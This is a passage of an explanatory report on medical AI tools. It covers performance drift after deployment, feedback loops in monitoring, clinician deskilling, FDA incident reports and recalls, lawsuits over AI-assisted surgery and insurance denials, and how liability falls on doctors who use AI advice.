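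The reviewers judged errors from the written record, which is a weakness because the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller records. A doctor who examined a child's ears might record it only when prompted, and so appear to make fewer errors with the tool even if the care was the same. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI also helped to run the study, so independent replication would be valuable. Penda joined the health organisation PATH in planning a randomised trial of the tool that would focus on patient outcomes.

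AI Consult is a more cautious use of a language model than asking one for a diagnosis. The clinician forms her own view first, and the tool interrupts only when it finds a possible mistake. She may not be able to verify every warning, but she can often act on one easily, by asking another question or ordering a test. PRAIM's safety net works similarly. Both studies suggest that the timing of advice deserves as much attention as its accuracy.

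### Rare harms, other sites and later versions

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of the 691 patients who used PreA alone had come to serious harm from its advice, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 230. At that rate, hundreds of patients would be injured if a large hospital system used it for 100,000 people. MASAI's AI group was large enough to rule out harms as rare as about 1 in 18,000, but only those that somebody was looking for and could attribute to the software.

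Trials also test software under particular conditions. Radiologists at one centre in Malmö read all of MASAI's mammograms, which came from one make of machine. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, adds in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the researchers did not record ethnicity, so nobody can tell from the trial whether the software works equally well for different ethnic groups.

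Even a well-tested program may need adjusting when it moves to new sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography system, which did better than the first human reader on 115,973 stored British mammograms. When researchers then ran it at 12 working sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that its alarm threshold needed resetting.

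Software also changes faster than trials finish. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its main result was published more than four years after the first woman enrolled. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares that version with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). It is probably at least as good for MASAI's purpose, but the trial cannot confirm this, because a different spread of scores would send different women to a second reader and might change how radiologists respond to what they see.

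Lång and colleagues have stored the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This is far cheaper than another trial of 100,000 people and should reveal whether a version has become worse at finding cancer. It won't show how radiologists would read the images when they see the new scores.

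## How performance changes unnoticed after deployment

A trial or validation measures a tool's performance over a limited period, but hospitals then use the tool for years. If patients, equipment, records or medical practice change in that time, the tool's accuracy can change too, even if the software stays the same. This performance drift is a problem for people who rely on a tool's track record because they can't check its advice. The record may no longer apply, and they will see no sign of this on the screen.

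### Changed patients and changed equipment

The best-known case of a change in the patient population comes from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after the hospitals' first Covid cases. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from about 9% three weeks before those cases to 21% three weeks after. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

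Cancelled operations explain part of the rise, because they removed many of the healthier patients. But on their own, they would have raised the rate only to 14%, the same 953 alerts among the 6,634 remaining patients. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients, the model's response to Covid, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell from their counts how much each contributed. They point out that even correct alerts might not have helped much, since hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis.

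The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid admission, because nurses reported that there were too many. Pausing them without waiting for proof that accuracy had fallen seems right, since most of the tool's alerts had been false even before the pandemic.

Changes to equipment can suddenly alter a tool's behaviour. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues tested a commercial breast-screening program in the UK (*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, 2023). The program's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment. Resetting its threshold reduced recalls from 47.7% of women to 13.0%. With a separate threshold for each version of the equipment's software, the program would still have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers screening had found.

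*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the same case, but puts the increase at about fourfold. It reports that the upgrade sharpened or softened the images so slightly that people could hardly see the change. The audit covered 498 British mammography systems of seven models. Each model had between two and seven versions of its workstation software in use, and some clinics had their own image settings. The researchers did not run AI on the images, so the audit shows how many chances for drift there are but not how often it happens.

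The recall rate of Google's mammography system also varied with the scanner. On stored British mammograms, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that in the silent test, the system initially recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The test led researchers to reset the system's threshold.

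Yet the system's AUC was 0.98 on both the 2016 images and the 2023 images. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed that the number of recalls had doubled.

Resetting thresholds only partly solves the problem. In the Swiss study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each of three devices cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third, but radiologists would still have had to discuss at least twice as many cases as they do now.

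### Changed records and changed practice

A tool that reads hospital records depends on how staff and software store them. Published cases from tools in live use seem to be scarce, but a 2019 experiment by Bret Nestor and colleagues shows how much a change in record-keeping can matter. They used intensive care records from a Boston hospital that switched record-keeping systems in 2008. The same measurement, such as heart rate, could have a different code in each system, so a model trained on the old codes lost some of its inputs. One model's AUC for predicting death fell by 0.29. When the researchers grouped the codes by meaning, so that both codes counted as heart rate, the AUC fell by only 0.06.

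A hospital would probably notice if most of a tool's inputs went missing, but it might not notice if one input out of fifty did, or if new billing rules led staff to record a diagnosis they used to leave out.

Doctors can also cause drift by changing what they order. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals with a model that predicted each day whether a patient would die within two weeks. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests: BNP, which helps diagnose heart failure, and D-dimer, which helps rule out blood clots. The model's AUC then fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the change in BNP testing, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Some of these groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

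A likely explanation is that the model, like Epic's first sepsis score, had learned partly from doctors' suspicions. Whether a doctor orders a BNP test reveals less about those suspicions once doctors order the test more freely or stop using it.

Some changes that look important do no harm, so a hospital can't judge from the size of a change whether it matters to the tool. When two of the Toronto hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version, Subasri and colleagues found no shift in the data. The study is recent, but its data end in August 2020, and the model was never used to guide care.

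### Why the people using the tool do not notice

Suppose a hospital has five confirmed cases of sepsis a month and its alert's sensitivity falls from 85% to 75%. The expected number of missed cases rises from 0.75 to 1.25 a month, or one more every two months. These additional cases are spread over all the doctors and nurses on every shift, so most staff will never see one.

A missed case produces no alert, so nothing connects it with the software. Clinicians who notice it will see an ordinary late diagnosis. The Michigan nurses noticed a change because it brought more alerts. If Covid had instead made the model miss patients, there would have been fewer alerts and probably nobody would have complained.

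Changes in performance are harder to notice when a tool works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* explains that hospitals normally find reading errors by auditing discrepancies. If software clears an X-ray and no radiologist looks at it, there is no second reading to compare with the software's.

Even researchers who were watching closely would have had trouble distinguishing a real decline from chance in Google's live test in London, because recall and detection varied so much from week to week for both the human readers and the AI. The test found 73 cancers among 9,266 women.

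### How long a fall takes to detect

A hospital can work out how many confirmed cases it needs. Let *p0* be the old sensitivity and *p1* the new one. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (a one-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of cases is approximately

*n* = [(1.645·√(*p0*(1 − *p0*)) + 0.842·√(*p1*(1 − *p1*))) / (*p0* − *p1*)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.842 from the 80%. For a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, this gives [(0.587 + 0.365) / 0.10]², or about 90 cases, which take 18 months to collect at five a month. By then the tool will have missed about nine more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity, and the test still has a one-in-five chance of not detecting the fall.

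Smaller falls take much longer:

| Sensitivity falls from 85% to | Confirmed cases needed | At 5 cases a month | At 50 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | about 25 | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 75% | about 90 | 18 months | under 2 months |
| 80% | about 340 | nearly 6 years | 7 months |

These times are optimistic because they assume that the fall happened all at once, just before the hospital began counting, and that the hospital finds the cases the tool missed. If doctors order the confirming tests only for patients with an alert, the measured sensitivity will stay near 100% however bad the tool becomes. A hospital can't shorten the wait by repeating the same statistical test every month, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Methods for continuous monitoring allow for this by setting stricter limits.

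The last column might describe ten hospitals that pool their cases. Pooling works well for detecting a fall in sensitivity that affects all of them, such as one caused by a new virus. But if only one hospital upgrades its scanners and its sensitivity falls by ten points, the pooled sensitivity would fall by only one point.

### When a correct alert looks like a mistake

So far the calculation assumes that somebody can tell whether an alert was right. But doctors act on alerts, and what they do can change the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours in patients with sepsis. The sequence goes like this:

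- The model correctly gives a patient a high risk.
- Her doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone.
- The treatment works, and her blood pressure never drops.
- The hospital later compares the prediction with the outcome and records a false alarm.

The effect can be large. Suppose there are 200 patients and the model flags 100 of them. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would have had the predicted drop. Now suppose that treatment prevents half the drops among the flagged patients:

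| | If nobody acted on the alerts | If treatment prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients whose blood pressure drops | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients whose blood pressure drops | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 40 of 50, or 80% | 20 of 30, or 67% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but both of its scores are lower in the second because it helped to protect 20 people. If the treatment had worked every time, the apparent positive predictive value would have been zero.

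Retraining the model on these results can harm patients. In the new data, patients like those it flagged have a 20% risk, so the retrained model gives them a lower score. If the hospital's alert goes off at 30%, it no longer goes off for these patients. Doctors then stop treating them early, and 40 of them have the drop instead of 20. Caruana's pneumonia network made a similar error about asthma, but its data were misleading because of the hospital's ordinary treatment, whereas here they are misleading because the model's alerts led to effective early treatment.

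### When a prediction brings about its own outcome

Feedback can also make a bad tool look good. For example, a model that predicts which patients will die after a cardiac arrest might label 20 patients as almost certain to die, although four would have recovered with continued care. If their doctors trust the prediction and withdraw life support from all 20, every patient will die, and all the predictions will look correct in the hospital's records.

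Nobody can discover the four mistakes from those records. Retraining on the new data would make matters worse, because the model would learn that patients like these never survive.

In a 2025 paper, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed mathematically that a model can harm a group of patients after deployment and still distinguish well between those who do badly and those who do not. If a prediction of failure leads doctors to give up on treatment, good monitoring results are therefore only weak evidence in the model's favour. The same could happen less dramatically if patients were kept out of rehabilitation because a model scored them as unlikely to benefit, and they then failed to improve.

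The two kinds of feedback require opposite corrections, so a hospital can't interpret the tool's accuracy without knowing what its doctors do with the predictions.

### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest remedy is to run a small silent trial for as long as the tool is in use, by withholding some alerts at random. The tool still calculates its score for those patients, but doctors don't see it, so it can't influence what they do. The hospital can also measure whether the alerts help by comparing patients whose doctors saw the alert with patients whose doctors didn't.

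If a hospital withholds some alerts, a patient who needed one may not get it. When nobody knows whether the alerts help, withholding a few is no worse than running a trial, and MetroHealth did much the same with Epic's first model. Withholding alerts is much harder to justify when a trial has shown that they save lives. A hospital could withhold only the alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful, but it would then learn little about the patients at highest risk.

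Withholding alerts is also slow. If the hospital with five sepsis cases a month hid the scores of a tenth of its patients, it would collect one usable case every two months and need 15 years to reach 90. The method is practical mainly for large hospital groups or for conditions much more common than sepsis.

If a hospital instead leaves the alerts on and judges the tool only by untreated patients, it will be looking mostly at people with low scores, who are a poor guide to how the tool performs for everyone else. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that monitoring can still be reliable if the hospital compares patients with similar characteristics and one of two conditions holds. Either doctors' choice of whom to treat must be effectively random among patients who look the same in the records, or any bias in that choice must stay constant over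 time.

Neither condition is easy to check. Doctors often treat a patient because he looks ill, which may not be in the record, and their trust in the tool is likely to change as they get used to it. The same paper used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, no untreated high-risk patients remain to check its predictions against.

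Another approach is to monitor the tool's inputs and outputs instead of patient outcomes. Subasri and colleagues compared the model's recent predictions with earlier ones over a moving 14-day window, which can reveal a change long before anyone knows which patients died. Updating the model whenever this method detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic. However, the method shows only that something has changed. Staff still have to find out whether the change matters, and they will spend time on harmless ones. The method would also have detected nothing in the cardiac arrest example, where the patients and the scores stayed the same.

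Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried similar monitoring on two chest X-ray programs at two NHS trusts. Most of the unusual images had quality problems that staff could fix, and the programs' outputs were mostly stable. The study used stored X-rays, and some of its authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second trust's data, so two of the three kinds of monitoring have results from only one trust.

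For tools that work alone, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared. Of these remedies, only this one checks directly for missed cases. If the software misses something important in one of every 200 X-rays it clears, a radiologist would have to read about 400 to find two mistakes, which takes up some of the time the software was meant to save.

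Monitoring is of little use if a hospital tracks the wrong measure. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that average performance is not the only option and may not be the best one. The Toronto results support monitoring groups of patients separately, but each group has fewer cases, so it takes longer to tell whether performance has changed.

### The human check can drift too

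Hospitals often count on doctors to catch a tool's mistakes, which assumes that the doctors' own skill stays the same. A Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025), cast doubt on this assumption. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. Once the centres had the software, the date of each examination determined whether doctors used the software.

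Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors may have become less motivated and focused when the software was off. If so, trials of the software may have exaggerated its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group had lost some of their ability to work without it. In the later period, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, but both rates were below the earlier 28.4%.

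The 25.3% detection rate with AI can also count against the deskilling explanation, because it was lower than the same doctors' rate without AI a few months before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that something else may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. The patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

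The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 26% instead of 22.4%. The centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

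van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, object to the word "deskilling". They prefer "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise a task less when a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other things. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work with the software off. These are sensible proposals, but the letter treats the effect as established. The reply from the Polish researchers is more cautious and calls their study "hypothesis-generating".

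A better-designed study has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers planned the comparison in advance and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

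| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results a reassuring signal too.

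The Norwegian trial does not fully refute the Polish study. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a modest decline, and it did not count the smallest polyps, which doctors may be most likely to overlook when they stop searching carefully. The software also did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors while they used it, so they had little reason to depend on it. Still, the evidence for a large, general loss of skill after a few months now looks weak. Nobody has yet followed doctors who have used such software for ten years, or who trained with it from the start.

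Doctors' willingness to disagree with the software can also change over time. Luis and colleagues asked eight readers at the two trusts to accept or reject the software's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, which the researchers take as a sign of growing automation bias. The readers may instead have learned, correctly, that the software was usually right. The study had no reference standard, so it could not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a hospital that uses doctors' agreement to measure accuracy could record an improvement while the software got worse.

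### Who monitors now

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI after introducing it, but most of those had no continuous way to detect drift. An interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, found that drift was a common experience among participants. Drift can go unnoticed because a vendor can't see a hospital's outcomes, the hospital often can't see inside the vendor's model, and the radiology department may not know that an engineer has upgraded the scanner.

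Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US have all spent the year moving more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use. He adds that this will benefit patients only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring.

In the United States, the FDA has contracted ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical devices, to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices over time in the hospitals that use them. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026, as reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part. The monitoring system is still only planned, and Schabacker did not give a timetable, the value of the contract or the name of any participating hospital.

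He also wants hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to override, suspend and reinstate it. Michigan could act within weeks in 2020 because someone was able to switch off the alerts when the nurses complained. A national system could detect less obvious failures by pooling cases from many hospitals. To trace a drop in performance to its cause, it would also need each hospital to record which versions of the tool, the scanner software and the record system it was running at the time.

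## Incident reports, recalls and lawsuits

Until ECRI's monitoring system exists, the public will learn about harm from clinical software mostly when somebody files a report with the FDA, a company recalls a product or a patient sues.

### How a failure becomes a report

The FDA publishes reports of device problems in a database called MAUDE. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that would probably contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals also have to report, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

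These rules suit a pump that stops or an implant that breaks. A wrong answer from an algorithm is harder to recognise. Suppose software leaves a cancer unmarked on a mammogram, and a radiologist who might otherwise have called the woman back for more tests reports the image as normal. Another doctor finds the cancer two years later. The hospital has the radiologist's signed report, but often no record of what the software showed. To report the error, someone would first have to suspect the software and then find out which version was running that day.

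A miss may not count as a malfunction, because the retinal reader misses about one in eight patients with the disease even when it works as specified. The manufacturer would still have to report a miss if it learned that the mistake might have contributed to a serious injury, but a clinic has little reason to treat each miss as a fault.

Many of the reports that do arrive are too vague to use. Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices in 2024 and judged that 108 might involve the AI, while another 148 contained too little information to tell. Reuters later found at least 1,401 reports about products on the FDA's AI list, filed between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), also describes 16 reports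 that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to the way data were displayed, and had told the FDA that some came from "user confusion". The company may be right, but outsiders can't check its conclusion because it declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

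The absence of reports is not very reassuring either. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices and found no report or notice for 826. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, including 22 of those 826. The search relied on matching names, so it may have missed some reports. Even so, a hospital that checked these databases before buying would have found no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

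### What recalls show

A company usually starts a recall itself, and the remedy may be a software update that leaves the device in use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, or 6.3% of the total. The manufacturers' stated causes fell mainly into four groups:

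| Cause | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues say is about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. The 43% is a share of recalls, though Reuters described it as twice the recall rate. Only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. The share is also high partly because many AI devices were still too new by November 2024 to have had a late recall. The researchers' survival analysis, which allows for this, still shows the risk falling with time, from 3.4% in the first year to an average of about 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that. So recalls do seem to be concentrated early, but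 less than the 43% suggests.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and specialty. This fits the idea that testing on patients catches faults before a product goes on sale. But the analysis did not adjust for whether the software was standalone or built into equipment. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12.1% of the combined products and only 2.1% of the standalone software. A scanner can need a recall for reasons unrelated to its AI, and its maker may have had less reason to run a clinical study.

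Ren and colleagues did allow for this difference, and the link between missing evidence and recalls became much weaker. For a typical radiology product combining software and equipment, with no earlier safety reports, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. The gap in recall risk could be real, but 43 recalled devices are too few to be confident of it.

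Recalls also depend on someone looking for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors may lead companies to rush launches. Large companies may also have more customers to complain and more staff to investigate. If so, a small company's lack of recalls could mean only that nobody has checked its devices.

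### A navigation system for sinus surgery

Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it, and they can't see through the bone. The TruDi Navigation System shows a surgeon where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head. Its supplier, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software.

According to the Reuters investigation, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One describes a punctured skull base, and two describe strokes after damage to a major artery.

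Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. One suit alleges that the TruDi system was "arguably safer" before Acclarent added AI. The other alleges that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury, and that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during the operation. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

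The alleged failure is plausible. A surgeon who can't see an artery has to rely on the screen, and if the screen shows the instrument a few millimetres from its true position, she may have no warning until the patient bleeds. But the same failure could happen without AI. Acclarent said the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated a path between two points. Locating the instrument is a separate task, which navigation systems did before they used machine learning. Investigators would need the system's logs from each operation to find out whether the AI contributed.

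The rise from 8 reports to more than 100 can't show that the system became more dangerous, because nobody has published how many operations surgeons performed with it in each period. Suppose surgeons working without navigation injured 1 patient in 1,000. If the 10 injuries came from 5,000 operations, that would mean the system doubled the risk, but if they came from 50,000, it would mean the system cut the risk by four-fifths. Publicity can also increase reporting, and several reports can describe the same incident. The two lawsuits are not independent evidence, since the same surgeon, then a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations.

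### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, to hospitals in several countries without taking it through FDA review. Its problems became public in July 2018, when the health news site STAT reported on leaked internal IBM presentations that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, a man with lung cancer was already bleeding severely, and the system suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre that helped to train the system, said it believed the example came from testing and not from the care of a real patient.

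The documents also help explain how such advice could arise. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the system largely on hypothetical patients and their own preferred treatments. The system could therefore learn what a few specialists at one hospital would recommend, but not what happened to patients who received those treatments. Researchers usually tested it by counting how often it agreed with other doctors. Where they agreed, the system only matched what oncologists already thought, and the test could not show which was right when they disagreed, as they often did in South Korea and Denmark.

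An oncologist could have caught Watson's error because the drug's label warned about bleeding. Watson's record is therefore better evidence of poor training and testing than of harm from deference. IBM has since discontinued the product.

### An algorithm and nursing-home coverage

After a hospital stay, many older Americans need a few weeks in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. A program called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with earlier patients. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans (private insurance that replaces standard Medicare for older people).

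The families of two members who had died sued in 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements, according to the federal court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the families also say the tool overrode doctors' decisions and that they had to pay for care themselves. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide.

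InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by STAT that managers set a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is accurate, employees could formally disagree with the forecast but had almost no room to do so. Such a target would also make the forecast look more accurate than it was. If the insurer stops paying after day 20 and the patient goes home because she can't afford day 21, her recorded stay matches the forecast.

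The complaint alleges a 90% error rate because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. It also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so the reversal rate can't be applied to all denials. But it is high enough that an insurer acting in good faith should want to review a random sample of the denials that weren't appealed.

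In February 2025 a judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, including breach of contract. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) explains that the ruling lets the plaintiffs ask how the algorithm works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, but does not decide who is right. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. No court has yet found that the tool caused a wrongful denial.

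A newer dispute concerns Medicare itself, which is testing AI in six states to reduce wasteful procedures. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes an 83-year-old Seattle man with a painful back condition whose doctors asked three times for approval of a steroid injection. Medicare refused each time, and he learned after the third refusal that AI had been involved. The programme's published rules require a licensed clinician to make any refusal, but a patient cannot tell whether that clinician studied his case or simply approved the software's answer.

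### Claims against the NHS

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, calls AI "relatively novel from a claims perspective" in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* and asks hospitals to report possible claims early. The guidance gives no count of claims so far and describes no individual case.

A low count of claims involving AI would prove little. NHS Resolution's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records 15,236 new clinical claims and reported incidents in a year, but warns that claims can take many years to arrive and represent "only a fraction" of incidents. The way NHS Resolution classifies claims may also hide the role of software. When asked under freedom of information law how many claims since 2014 had AI or other technology as a primary cause, it matched the request to its categories for equipment malfunction,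 lack of facilities or equipment, and problems with medical records. A claim over a cancer that a radiologist missed would more naturally go under delayed diagnosis, whatever her software had shown her.

Sánchez describes accountability for AI advice as spread among developers, hospitals and users. But NHS Resolution expects patients to claim against the NHS body that treated them far more often than against the AI's maker. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's reading of a statement by legal experts, says that a hospital trust must choose appropriate tools and train its clinicians, and is also liable when its employees use AI negligently. The trust may later recover money from the developer, which is much easier if its contract provides for that.

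A patient must also prove that the negligence probably caused the harm, which can exclude serious losses. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly reassured a man about a lump that turned out to be cancer. The delay cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, but the House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. If a faulty tool caused the same delay for 100 similar patients, about 17 more of them would die within ten years, and all 100 might lose in court.

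### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what the doctor did, and whether that view stands up to logic. American courts similarly compare the doctor with the accepted standard of care. Neither test asks directly whether the software was right. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this means for an American doctor with an AI tool. The cases in which a patient comes to harm look roughly like this:

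| The tool recommends | The doctor | Her legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, wrongly | Follows it | Probably protected |
| Standard care, rightly | Rejects it | Probably liable |
| Unusual care, wrongly | Follows it | Probably liable |
| Unusual care, rightly | Rejects it and gives standard care | Probably protected |

The safest policy for the doctor is to give standard care whatever the tool recommends. But the doctor then loses the tool's advice when it could be most valuable, which is when the tool has detected something unusual about the patient. The standard can also change. If most radiologists come to rely on a program that has done well in trials, a radiologist who ignores it may find it harder to defend herself. The program's better average accuracy would not decide the case, because the court would still consider what she could reasonably have understood and done at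 the time.

Experiments with members of the public suggest that jurors already give some weight to the software's advice. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor's decision more reasonable if the doctor had accepted an AI system's advice to give standard care, but not if the doctor had rejected its advice to do something unusual. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Both studies used short written cases, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses argue over how often the AI raised false alarms.

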